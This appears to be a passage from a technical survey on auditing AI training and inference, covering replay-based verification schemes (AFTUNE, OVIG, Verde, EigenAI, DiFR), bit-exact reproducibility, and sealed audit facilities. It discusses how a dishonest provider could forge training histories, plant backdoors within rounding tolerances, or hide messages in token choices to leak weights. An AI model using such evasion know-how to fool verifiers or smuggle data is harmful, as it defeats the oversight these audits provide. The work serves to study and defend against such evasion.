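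A weight snapshot taken by chip firmware contains only the shard of the model on that chip, so a forger needs a training history that matches that shard and can invent the rest of the model. Shavit argues informally that this is probably about as hard as forging a history for the whole model, because the invented layers would have to feed the real shard the right inputs and gradients throughout training.

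The Verifier also has some advantages. The Prover has to commit to its transcript before it knows how the Verifier will test it, and the Verifier can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Baker and colleagues add that forging a transcript takes chip time. If the Verifier can account for nearly all the Prover's chips, the Prover has little computing power left for a forgery, and the problem becomes closer to the original Proof-of-Learning problem. Counting chips and their working hours therefore also makes the replays more trustworthy.

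### Constraints that make faking harder

**Random starting weights.** Choi and colleagues take away the Prover's choice of starting point by calculating a seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d_1), H(d_2), …, H(d_a), r).

Here d_1 to d_a are the training examples and r is a 32-bit number that the Prover picks, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. A public random-number generator turns s into both the starting weights and the order of the data. The Verifier can repeat the calculation from the hashes alone. Changing one bit of one example produces different starting weights and a completely different order.

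Requiring a random start also stops the Prover from reporting one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Without that rule, a run above a compute limit could look like several runs below it.

However, developers often have good reason to start from an existing model. Jia and colleagues would then require a proof for each earlier model, back to a random start. An honest developer has to pass every check, so if each of five proofs has a 99 percent chance of passing, the whole chain has a 95 percent chance.

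Shavit proposes that the Prover hash its data and settings before training, and that the chip's firmware log the hash to prove that it predates any snapshot. At that point the Prover cannot know which weights the run will produce, so it cannot tailor a false history to them. The random data order in Choi and colleagues' scheme makes such tailoring harder still, because the Prover chooses its examples without knowing what state the model will be in when it reaches each one.

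Reinforcement learning undermines both protections. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the scored attempts become the data for the next training steps. Those data do not exist when training starts, so the Prover cannot hash or shuffle them in advance, and by the time they exist, the Prover already knows the current weights. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. The protocol can handle data that arrive in successive batches, with a new seed for each, but only if every batch is too large for the Prover to keep trying seeds until it finds a convenient order.

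This gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason and act as agents. One possible remedy is to check how the data was generated too. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could supply the program that produced any synthetic data. They also suggest feeding a value from the Verifier into a job while it runs, so that later outputs depend on that value and cannot have been produced before it was supplied. It is still unclear how well either idea would work for reinforcement learning at scale.

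Linked receipts show whether each segment starts from the weights that ended the previous one. But if the Prover has joined two runs, only the segment at the join is false, and a random sample of reruns will probably miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer to test every segment with checks that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, memorization of recent data, and plausible improvement in the model's performance over time.

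**Code that really trains.** A rerun uses the Prover's own program, which might arrive at the logged weights by some route other than learning. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the Prover to divide its code into standard parts, so that every update has the form

W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i),

where W_i are the weights at step i, g_1 to g_i are the gradients so far, and u is a short, simple update rule. The Verifier can then replace the Prover's gradient calculation with one it knows to be correct and see whether the result changes. A developer might need two versions of its code, one arranged for inspection and one for speed.

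Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen constraints but do not know which combination would be enough to rule out false histories.

### AFTUNE: replaying a few layers at a time

Two systems published in 2026 apply these checks to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune and run a model whose weights the company keeps secret. The customer wants evidence that the company did the work as agreed.

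The AFTUNE system replays parts of the job later in a trusted execution environment on the company's ordinary processors. In tests, the protected memory held 16 gigabytes, while a model with 14 billion weights takes about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. AFTUNE therefore divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company stores the activations and gradients that cross the edges of each block, along with the weights and optimizer state at the block's first and last steps. It sends the customer hashes of all this data.

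When the customer later picks a block, the protected environment recomputes it and compares the results with the stored values, within a tolerance. Each block's output is the next block's input, so in principle the customer could verify the entire run block by block, without loading the whole model into protected memory.

| Model | Extra time for full fine-tuning | Storage per 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|
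| Qwen2.5-14B (language, 14 billion weights) | 14–32% | 165–315 gigabytes |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language, 8 billion weights) | 18–36% | 131–201 gigabytes |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 25–83% | 10–35 gigabytes |
| ViT-Large (images) | 26–71% | 2.3–6.5 gigabytes |

The lowest figures are for the largest blocks, which need fewer hashes but take longer to check. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-weight model on 2,048 examples took 130 seconds with blocks of four layers and 16 steps. Checking one of those blocks took 84 seconds, after up to 35 seconds of preparation. The customer would therefore check only a sample. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking ten at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, provided the check recognizes every false block.

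Storage is the bigger obstacle, since about two minutes of fine-tuning produced at least 165 gigabytes of records. The company can delete them after the audit. Or it could keep only the hashes and repeat the entire run if the customer asks for an audit, which would double the computation.

AFTUNE can check inference in the same way. It slowed the 14-billion-weight model's answers by 8 to 14 percent and stored 1.4 to 5.9 megabytes per request. But Jin and colleagues found that in many configurations using bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, honest rounding differences were about as large as deliberate changes to the activations that altered the model's answer. No tolerance could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the honest differences were far smaller than the harmful changes. Companies that serve models at 16 bits to save memory and time would have to give up some of that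 saving to make their models' answers checkable.

Checks on training were more reliable. Even at 16-bit precision, the smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor or altered a chosen answer were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences.

### OVIG: comparing gradients instead of weights

The OVIG system of Su and colleagues checks a rerun by comparing gradients instead of measuring a single distance between weights. That distance can be small even if the rerun goes wrong in a few places, and training programs often scale or limit updates, which shrinks a deviation's effect on the weights.

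A checker reruns a sampled interval from its committed starting weights. It then calculates two gradients on the same batch of data, one at the weights the rerun reached and one at the weights the provider committed to for the end of the interval. The checker ranks the differences between corresponding gradient values and compares them with a limit at each of a series of percentiles, which keeps many small differences from masking a few large ones. Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on nine kinds of Nvidia chip and one kind of AMD chip, then tripled those limits as a safety margin.

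The first tests of OVIG were against a provider that cut corners by dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, or altering the input data. The tests covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, and 200 of the 1,000 intervals in each trial were tampered with. OVIG rejected every tampered interval. Typical gradient differences were hundreds to millions of times the limits.

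In a harder test, a provider that knew the limits tried to change 100 chosen predictions while staying within them. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the provider changed 86 of the 100 when nothing constrained it, and none under OVIG. Proof-of-Learning's distance check also stopped every change when the checker replayed single steps. But it let through 13 percent of the changes with intervals of 100 steps and all of them with intervals of 2,000, while OVIG still let through none.

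The memorization test from Proof-of-Training-Data did not reduce the provider's success. However, Su and colleagues compared only that test, which Choi and colleagues use to pick segments for rerunning, so the result does not show how the full Proof-of-Training-Data procedure would have done.

Long intervals make the audit practical by reducing the computation and storage it needs. For a run of a million steps, Su and colleagues estimate that five checkers auditing 5 percent of the intervals would add 14.3 percent to the computation if each interval had 2,000 steps. With one-step intervals, the total would be about 16 times the computation of training alone, mostly due to opening and authenticating so many records. Lengthening the intervals from one step to 2,000 also cuts the provider's storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

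The estimates leave out the work of setting the limits, and reusing limits under new conditions can cause false alarms. When Su and colleagues reused limits with different chips or input lengths, OVIG rejected at most 0.1 percent of honest intervals. When they changed the dataset, it rejected up to 1.1 percent. At that rate, an honest provider would have about a 24 percent chance of failing at least one of the 25 checks in an audit of the million-step run. The parties would have to measure new limits whenever the training changed substantially, or agree to repeat a failed check before treating it as a violation.

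OVIG also covers only deviations that show up in the gradients. It does not address direct tampering with the optimizer's tallies, and its protection against small manipulations rests on the particular attacks Su and colleagues tried.

### The distance to frontier training

Jin and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion weights, and Su and colleagues' had four billion. In most of Su and colleagues' tests, training changed only about 25 million weights, although a check of honest runs went up to roughly a billion. Llama 3.1 405B has 29 times as many weights as the larger of these models, and its developer trained all of them from scratch.

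The difference in computation is far greater. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives about 6.5 × 10^18 operations for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly six million times as many.

Some costs should grow roughly in proportion to the model and stay at a similar percentage of the training bill, but storage could become awkward. OVIG's million-step example keeps 501 checkpoints of 25 million weights each. If the provider trained all 405 billion weights with the Adam optimizer, each checkpoint would take about 4 terabytes and the set about 2 petabytes. Storing them is affordable next to the cost of such a run, but the replays would need a very large cluster. If the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations were spread over a million steps, each step would take about six seconds on the original 16,384 chips, so checking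 one interval of 2,000 steps would take a cluster of the same size a little over three hours.

With AFTUNE's blocks, a verifier might be able to check such a model using far fewer chips, since each check needs only a few layers. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a run spread over thousands of chips, where the operator also splits individual layers and batches across machines.

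## Making a replay agree with the log

Proof-of-Learning, AFTUNE and OVIG all allow a margin for rounding, because an honest replay may not reproduce the logged numbers exactly. Any such margin leaves a dishonest Prover room for small changes. It also rules out the simplest check, hashing the replayed result and comparing it with the hash in the log, because that works only if honest replays match to the last bit.

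### Why honest replays differ

Computers round after nearly every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 10^8, the numbers this format can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10^8 leaves it unchanged. The 16-bit formats common in AI are much coarser, and in bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

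Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum that can have thousands of products. Chips split these sums into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the subtotals. The chip's circuits fix part of the order of addition. The matrix circuits of Nvidia's A100, for example, add eight products at a time, while other chips group them differently. The software library determines the rest of the order, and it may split the same sum differently depending on its version and the size of the matrices.

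In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that unmodified inference software gives identical results every time if these conditions stay the same, even on different cards of the same model. The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which parallel threads add their subtotals to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In the tests, only certain routines for unpacking compressed weights used atomic additions.

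Chatbots still give varying answers because the conditions rarely stay the same. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Changing the batch size changes the size of the matrices and often the order of addition. Willison (2025) summarizes work by Thinking Machines Lab that identified this as the main cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test from the same work in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

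Training magnifies the differences, because each step starts from the rounded results of the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues trained models with the same software, data order and random seed on three kinds of Nvidia chip. Runs on the same kind of chip could match exactly, but the weights from runs on different kinds drifted further apart as training went on.

### Tolerance or exact agreement

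An auditor can accept small differences and compare raw numbers, or remove the differences and compare hashes. Comparing raw numbers works on a wider range of hardware, but the Prover must store them, as in AFTUNE, or be able to regenerate them. A hash takes almost no space and can cover a lot of computation. Cankaya suggests hashing the activations at the last layer and last token of a long text, since they depend on almost everything the model calculated before.

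Exact agreement also prevents a Prover from blaming rounding for discrepancies that have other causes, such as secret messages in a model's choice of words, altered software, or undeclared requests processed alongside declared ones. But it requires both sides to control details that engineers normally leave to the software, and this often slows the chips down.

### Rounding the differences away

Srivastava and colleagues get matching results from different chips by calculating at a higher precision than the model needs. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits. Differences between chips affect only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them.

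Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that both parties round to whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.5000001 and the auditor gets 2.4999999, the trainer rounds to 3 and the auditor to 2. The trainer therefore logs "up", and the auditor also rounds to 3. But logging a direction for every value would cause new mismatches. If the trainer gets 2.9999999 and the auditor gets 3.0000001, both would round to 3 anyway, but an auditor told to round up would get 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near the halfway point, and "ignore" for all others.

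The method gave exact matches between every pair of the three chips, for an image classifier with 23 million weights (ResNet-50) and a language model with 117 million (GPT-2). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. With five entries packed into each byte, the log was up to 105 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 22 for GPT-2. Further compression reduced these to 91 and 18 megabytes.

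The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, out of tens or hundreds of millions of log entries, but the trainer cannot reliably predict which ones. The GPT-2 steps were also small, at eight texts of 64 tokens each. At the same log size per token, the 8.8-billion-token GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used to test their memorization check would need a log of about 310 terabytes, while the model's weights take up half a gigabyte.

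A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions to suit itself. With 20 near-ties in a step, it could choose among about a million slightly different outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every outcome still comes from the declared data and settings. The resulting models also differ from each other less than models trained on the same data in different orders. No one has yet fully analyzed what such a trainer could achieve.

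### Adding in the same order on every chip

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, remove the cause of the differences instead. Their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip. When it multiplies matrices A and B, each entry of the result is

C[i][j] = A[i][1] × B[1][j] + A[i][2] × B[2][j] + … + A[i][K] × B[K][j].

The entries of C don't depend on one another, so the chip can calculate them in parallel and in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the products from left to right. The library also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, whose results otherwise vary between systems.

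RepOps fixes the order of operations, so the auditor needs no rounding log, but this leaves parts of the chip idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer RepOps takes than standard software.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
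| Llama 1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Large matrices keep more of the chip busy, which helps explain why the result on the A100 was better for Llama 1B than for DistilBERT. But the comparison understates the slowdown for a frontier developer. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, because chips follow a common standard for it more reliably than for 16-bit arithmetic. The standard software in the comparison ran at 32 bits too, so the comparison leaves out the speed a developer would lose by switching from 16-bit training. RepOps also runs on only one chip at a time, so it can't yet reproduce a run spread over a cluster.

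### Deterministic training on one kind of chip

If the Prover and the auditor use the same kind of chip, they can leave its built-in order alone and control only the software. Small programs called kernels carry out individual operations on the chip, and the two parties can choose deterministic kernels and avoid those that use atomic additions.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead when training a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100s, and found that it depended on the length of the training texts.

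| Text length | Normal step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time goes to calculating gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Ordinary matrix multiplication adds only about 0.8 percent. On a training budget of $100 million, the total extra time would cost between $1.6 million and $8.2 million.

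The test divided the work between chips in a way that is easy to make deterministic. Tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer across several chips, usually the eight in one server, is harder to make deterministic. The chips have to add their partial results together, and Nvidia's fast method for doing this stops being deterministic when they exchange more than 128 megabytes at a time. The two deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found cut the transfer speed by 64 and 89 percent.

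Because these exchanges happen in every layer, the better setting could add 6 to 10 percent to the time each step takes, though it might add less because chips can calculate while they exchange data. At the slower speed, sending 100 megabytes takes about 0.6 milliseconds, which is shorter than a typical layer's calculations in a very large model. The researchers propose writing a special routine that adds the eight chips' results in a fixed order, which they expect would avoid most of the slowdown. They have not built it or measured tensor parallelism in a complete training run.

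Connections between servers caused no trouble in the test, but it used only two. A frontier run uses thousands, and an auditor would have to know the order in which they add up their gradients. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the Prover commit to that order in advance, along with the software versions and number formats. A smaller group of chips could then, in principle, calculate each server's gradients in turn and add them in the same order.

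Developers have their own reasons to make computation deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels for both training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead". The company uses them to find faults and to keep the stages of training consistent. If other developers do the same, an audit may add little to the overhead they already accept.

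### Finding the first wrong operation

Once honest replays match exactly, two parties can search their checkpoint hashes for the point where their runs diverge, as in the Merkle-tree scheme of Srivastava and colleagues. Suppose the Prover altered step 612,000 of the million-step run, and an auditor has rerun the whole job. They start at the midpoint:

1. After step 500,000, the hashes match, so the trouble comes later.
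2. After step 750,000, they differ, so it comes earlier.
3. After step 625,000, they differ again.
4. After step 562,500, they match.

Each comparison halves the range. After about 20 rounds, the parties agree on the state after step 611,999 and disagree on the state after step 612,000. In a sampled audit, the auditor would rerun only one stretch from a logged checkpoint, and searching a stretch of 1,000 steps would take ten rounds.

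Repeatedly halving the range of steps finds the first disagreement in few comparisons, but Arun and colleagues found that hashing every step would take too long. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with eight billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3. In Verde, each party therefore saves a limited number of checkpoints and sends all their hashes at once. For example, 100 checkpoints divide a million steps into stretches of 10,000. The parties rerun the first stretch where they disagree, save 100 new checkpoints within it, and repeat. Three rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, and the parties rerun about 1 percent of the original computation.

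A single training step of a large model may still be too much for a referee with one modest computer. Verde therefore divides the step into its operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and each party hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation on which the two lists differ, and then has three possible tasks:

- If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed description of the model.
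- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the checkpoint or earlier operation that produced it, where the parties still agree.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee reruns that one operation.

The largest operations need tens of megabytes of memory, whereas a full checkpoint takes many gigabytes.

Verde guarantees the right result only if at least one party is honest. If both lie, the referee will expose one of them and may accept the other's false result. Arun and colleagues worry that two cloud companies hired by the same customer might collude or share a faulty data center. Rival states are less likely to collude, but they would have to agree on a referee. The referee's final task is so small that each side could repeat it on a simple computer of its own, which might help them agree.

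The procedure identifies a wrong operation but not the reason for it. The cause may be a silent hardware error, which is to be expected in any large run and which no choice of kernels prevents. *EigenAI* traced some of its mismatches to faulty memory and now requires error-correcting memory. Investigators who know the exact operation can at least see whether the error looks like a single flipped bit or a change that would have benefited the Prover.

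### Inference when the batch keeps changing

For inference, the main task is either to stop the batch size from affecting the answer or to record the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result no matter how many others are processed with it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion weights gave bit-identical answers in 1,000 runs using these kernels. With the first version, a task took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62 percent longer, according to a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20 percent.

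Other developers have since adopted the idea and reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a negligible slowdown when its model generates text. *Detent* (November 2026), whose title claims "near-stock speed", keeps batch-invariant kernels but also prevents information about the current batch from affecting which kernel the software selects.

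Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those that nobody needs to reproduce. Their system generates text at full speed, then checks only the answers that must be reproducible and corrects them if necessary. That saves time for ordinary customers but would be little help in an audit, because the Prover doesn't know in advance which answers the Verifier will select and so has to be able to reproduce them all.

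Reproducible inference could also help with reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. *Detent* lists four projects that made text-generation and training software agree bit for bit. If the Prover also logged the random seeds, a Verifier could regenerate a model's attempts at a task and check that they came from the declared weights. This would not work for attempts that used a live website or another outside service, unless the Prover had recorded what the service returned.

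### Recording the batch size instead

Cankaya would keep the standard kernels and have the Prover log the size of each batch, which adds one whole number to the log each time the model runs. If a batch mixes requests at different stages, the Prover also has to log each request's stage and length. The log already has to include the chip type, the weights, the software versions and how the operator split the model across chips. An auditor with all of this can reproduce the rounding exactly, as long as the software uses no atomic additions.

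The rounding errors then become evidence. If the Prover declares a batch of four requests but secretly processes a fifth, the declared answers may have different low-order bits. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this difference, so a Verifier might prefer to forbid them. But an extra request would not always leave a trace. In Cankaya's tests, some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

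The auditor doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces how Nvidia chips round numbers, and it runs on an ordinary processor. To copy the shortcuts the chips use for functions such as exponentials, Cankaya recorded the chips' outputs for every possible 32-bit input. The emulator matched every intermediate value in the feed-forward part of a language model's layers on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention part, it matched all 71 million values for a text of 4,000 tokens.

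Emulation is slow, but checking a small sample takes little computing. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Three large server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day. Copying the chips' order of addition would take at least ten times as much work, so the Verifier would need about 30 processors.

So far, the emulator handles only inference on Nvidia chips, and Cankaya tested it on a model with four billion weights. Most frontier models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Cankaya expects the emulator to extend to these models because they need no new kinds of arithmetic. Training would be harder because common routines for calculating gradients use atomic additions.

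### EigenAI: one chip type and exact answers

*EigenAI* requires everyone who runs or checks a request to use the same type of chip and same software. Its kernels combine subtotals in a fixed order and never use atomic additions. The developers sent 1,000 prompts to two H100 machines and compared hashes of the prompts, the answers and the scores behind each token. All hashes matched across 10,000 runs. In separate tests, answers still matched when the batch size varied by 20 percent or other programs competed for the chip.

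The fixed kernels slowed inference by only about 1.8 percent. But when an A100 reran an H100's work, none of the results matched, even though the scores differed by about one part in ten million. A Verifier therefore has to keep a supply of every type of chip it may need to audit.

Even after 10,000 matches with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the statistical rule of three. At that rate, an audit of 3,200 honest records would produce about one false alarm.

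*EigenAI* settles disputes by vote. A randomly chosen committee reruns the request in trusted execution environments, and the original answer stands if at least two-thirds of the members find that it matches their own output byte for byte. Members put up money that they can lose, and the system assumes that honest members hold at least two-thirds of it. *Verde* needs only one honest party, because its referee checks the disputed operation directly.

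### DiFR: comparing answers despite the noise

The DiFR method of Karvonen and colleagues tolerates rounding differences but leaves the Prover little freedom in choosing words. A language model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. To vary its answers, the software adds a random number g to each score, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

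ℓ + T × g.

The random numbers come from a seed. A Verifier that knows the seed can recreate them and calculate which token it would have picked. If its total for that token is 5.20 and its total for the Prover's token is 5.19, rounding could easily explain the difference. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The Verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

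More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in the tests. The Prover does no extra work, and the Verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version with weights compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the text at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

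These results allow false alarms in 1 percent of honest batches of tokens, so a Verifier that tested 3,200 honest batches separately would flag about 32 of them. It would have to examine more tokens before accusing anyone, whereas with exact replay it could ask for an explanation after a single mismatch.

Mixed hardware makes small changes harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues combined honest results from A100 and H200 chips for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, DiFR's standard score missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a fault that made the software pick randomly between the top two tokens 1 percent of the time. The score detected both when the Verifier used the same setup as the Prover. Other ways of combining the gaps also helped, so a Verifier would probably run several tests at once.

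A second version compares compressed activations and needs far fewer tokens. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. Detecting the 8-bit working memory took less than half a byte per token when the chips matched, but up to 30 bytes for similar accuracy when an H200 checked an A100. However, this version shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, because a Prover could write the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards.

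The remaining freedom matters most if the Prover wants to smuggle out data. Suppose it could choose between two plausible tokens at one position in fifty without exceeding the normal noise. A data center producing 200 million tokens a second could then send half a megabyte a second through its choice of tokens, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about 23 days. This is a rough estimate, but it explains why Cankaya wants exact agreement, with the seed and the rounding both fixed so that the Prover has no choice of tokens.

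### Matching the method to the hardware

| Method | Largest model tested | Chips an auditor can use | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights, training | Three kinds of Nvidia chip | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus the log |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion, fine-tuning and inference | Any that follow the 32-bit standard | 58–374% more time |
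| Deterministic kernels (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 7 billion, training | The same kind | 1.6–8.2% more time |
| *EigenAI* | Not directly comparable, inference | The same kind | 1.8% more time |
| Logged batch size and emulation (Cankaya) | 4 billion, inference | Ordinary processors | Almost none for the Prover; slow for the auditor |
| DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | 30 billion, inference | Mixed, with a tolerance | None for the Prover; up to thousands of tokens per test |

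For a fixed cluster, deterministic kernels are the best choice. They add a few percent of overhead, work at the precision developers already use, and let the auditor compare hashes. The isolated computers for the audit can contain the same chips as the cluster. The Verifier also has to preserve the software, since Cankaya found differences of 1 to 5 percent in a model's activations between two versions of Nvidia's library. If an agreement allows challenges years later, someone also has to keep old chips working.

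When the auditor's chips differ from those that ran the original work, an auditor of inference can use DiFR to look for large or repeated changes, and use emulation on a smaller sample to check for hidden messages. No method is as practical for training. RepOps and rounding logs give exact matches across different chips, but only for small models and with high overhead. Until they improve, an auditor of training will have to compare gradients or weights within a tolerance, as OVIG does.

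A state that distrusts its rival's chips faces the mixed-hardware problem even when the Prover's cluster is uniform. It could run the full replay on the same kind of chip the Prover used, then recompute a random sample of the individual operations on its own processors. Cankaya's emulator can already do this recomputation for inference on Nvidia chips. Someone would first have to build an emulator for the gradient calculations before it could be done for training.

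## Auditing without revealing models, data or users

To replay a logged job, an auditor needs the model's weights and either the training data or the users' prompts. These are what the Prover most wants to protect. A rival that copied the weights would get a model for free that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the prompts may contain customers' private information or government secrets. Hashes reveal very little of this, so the main danger comes when the Verifier issues a challenge and someone has to replay the job with the real data.

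### Where information can escape

Some of the risk arises before any challenge, because the Prover has to keep prompts it might otherwise delete. Baker and colleagues point out that some AI companies offer customers "zero data retention", and that stored prompts could include medical records or classified intelligence. They suggest exempting customers who supply small amounts of data, and taking their word that their use was permitted. A large violation would then need an implausible number of accomplices. The Verifier would still have to check the identities of a few customers, in case one large user was posing as many small ones.

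The size and timing of the logs can also reveal a good deal. If each hash from a network tap covers 150 packets of one token each, anyone who counts the hashes can estimate how many tokens the data center sells. The 100,000-chip data center used earlier to estimate storage costs would send about 1.3 million hashes a second at full load, and if that number halved, a competitor would know that business had halved. Delaying the hashes hides exactly when each packet was sent but not the daily total.

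| Stage | What could leak | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the data | Prompts, training data and weights, through hackers or dishonest staff | The Prover's own security, and exemptions that reduce what it stores |
| Sending hashes | How busy the data center is, and short texts that someone can guess | Dummy traffic, and more text in each hash |
| Labeling the log | Whether a hash covers a chatbot's answer, a file download or something else | Vague public labels, with the details kept for the audit |
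| Replaying a job | Everything the job used | An isolated room |
| Reporting the verdict | The answer to whatever question the Verifier asked | Tests that both sides approve, and very short answers |
| Failing to report a verdict | One bit per check, if a computer fails on purpose | A limit on the number of faults |

### A neutral cluster

Shavit would replay the work on a neutral cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust. The cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so it can neither send the Prover's data away nor keep a copy. A third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. For a training run, a check would go as follows:

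1. The Prover gives the Verifier hashes of its settings, data and checkpoints. It may also have to say how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the Verifier can decide which stretches to examine.
2. The Verifier chooses some stretches and gives the cluster their hashes.
3. The Prover loads the data into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster reruns the training and compares part of the result with the weights that the chip's firmware recorded, within a tolerance.
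5. The cluster reports only "passed" or "failed".

If the transcript passes, the cluster can test it against the rules, for instance by running the finished model on a benchmark or searching a sample of the training data for forbidden material.

The cluster's chips have to be compatible with the Prover's, so Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of chip but admits that maintaining them could be difficult. A smaller cluster might be enough if the Prover did more of the computation. The Verifier could ask for extra checkpoints between two that the Prover had logged, and the Prover would recompute them in its own data center. The cluster would then only have to confirm that the model's error fell steadily from each checkpoint to the next.

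The larger difficulty is finding chips that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues reduce the need for it by dividing the security work. The Verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it has reason to believe the results. The Prover controls their surroundings. It can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, watch what appears on the screens, and check that nobody carries out a storage device. If it knows which tests the Verifier will run, it can also predict much of the result and check it for anything extra.

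Under this arrangement, only the Verifier's computers produce the verdict. The Prover can repeat the calculation in its own data center, but it cannot prove to anyone else that a "failed" verdict was wrong without showing them the data.

### A sealed facility with three computers

In Cankaya's working draft, each side brings its own computers and a third party brings another set, so the two sides don't need chips they both trust. The three small clusters sit in a sealed facility, perhaps only three server racks in size, inside the Prover's data center. They should have different suppliers and as little software in common as possible, so that one flaw doesn't affect all three. Each cluster gets the same inputs, and nothing leaves the facility until their outputs agree.

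The Verifier's challenges enter by a one-way optical link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. The Prover also puts glass splitters on both sides of the link so that it can see any light traveling the wrong way.

Inside, each party divides its cluster into two parts. A very simple computer, the instructor, handles the security-critical steps, such as comparing results. Ordinary AI chips, the executor, do the heavy calculation. The instructor gives the executor the inputs of the logged job but withholds the logged output, so an executor that someone has tampered with cannot simply copy it. The Verifier can therefore use fast chips that it does not trust, including chips of the same type as the Prover's.

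A Prover that had tampered with the executor could try to get around this protection by hiding the expected answer in the inputs. As a further check, Baker and colleagues suggest converting the Prover's code to run on the Verifier's hardware, or emulating the Prover's chips. One expert they interviewed estimated that emulation would take around 10,000 times as much computation as the original run, so it would suit only very small samples.

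The verdict goes out over the same kind of link that carries hashes from a network tap. This link strips out hidden signals and lets both sides see exactly what is sent. If the record passes, the message contains only the hashes that the Verifier challenged. If the record breaks a rule, the message could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

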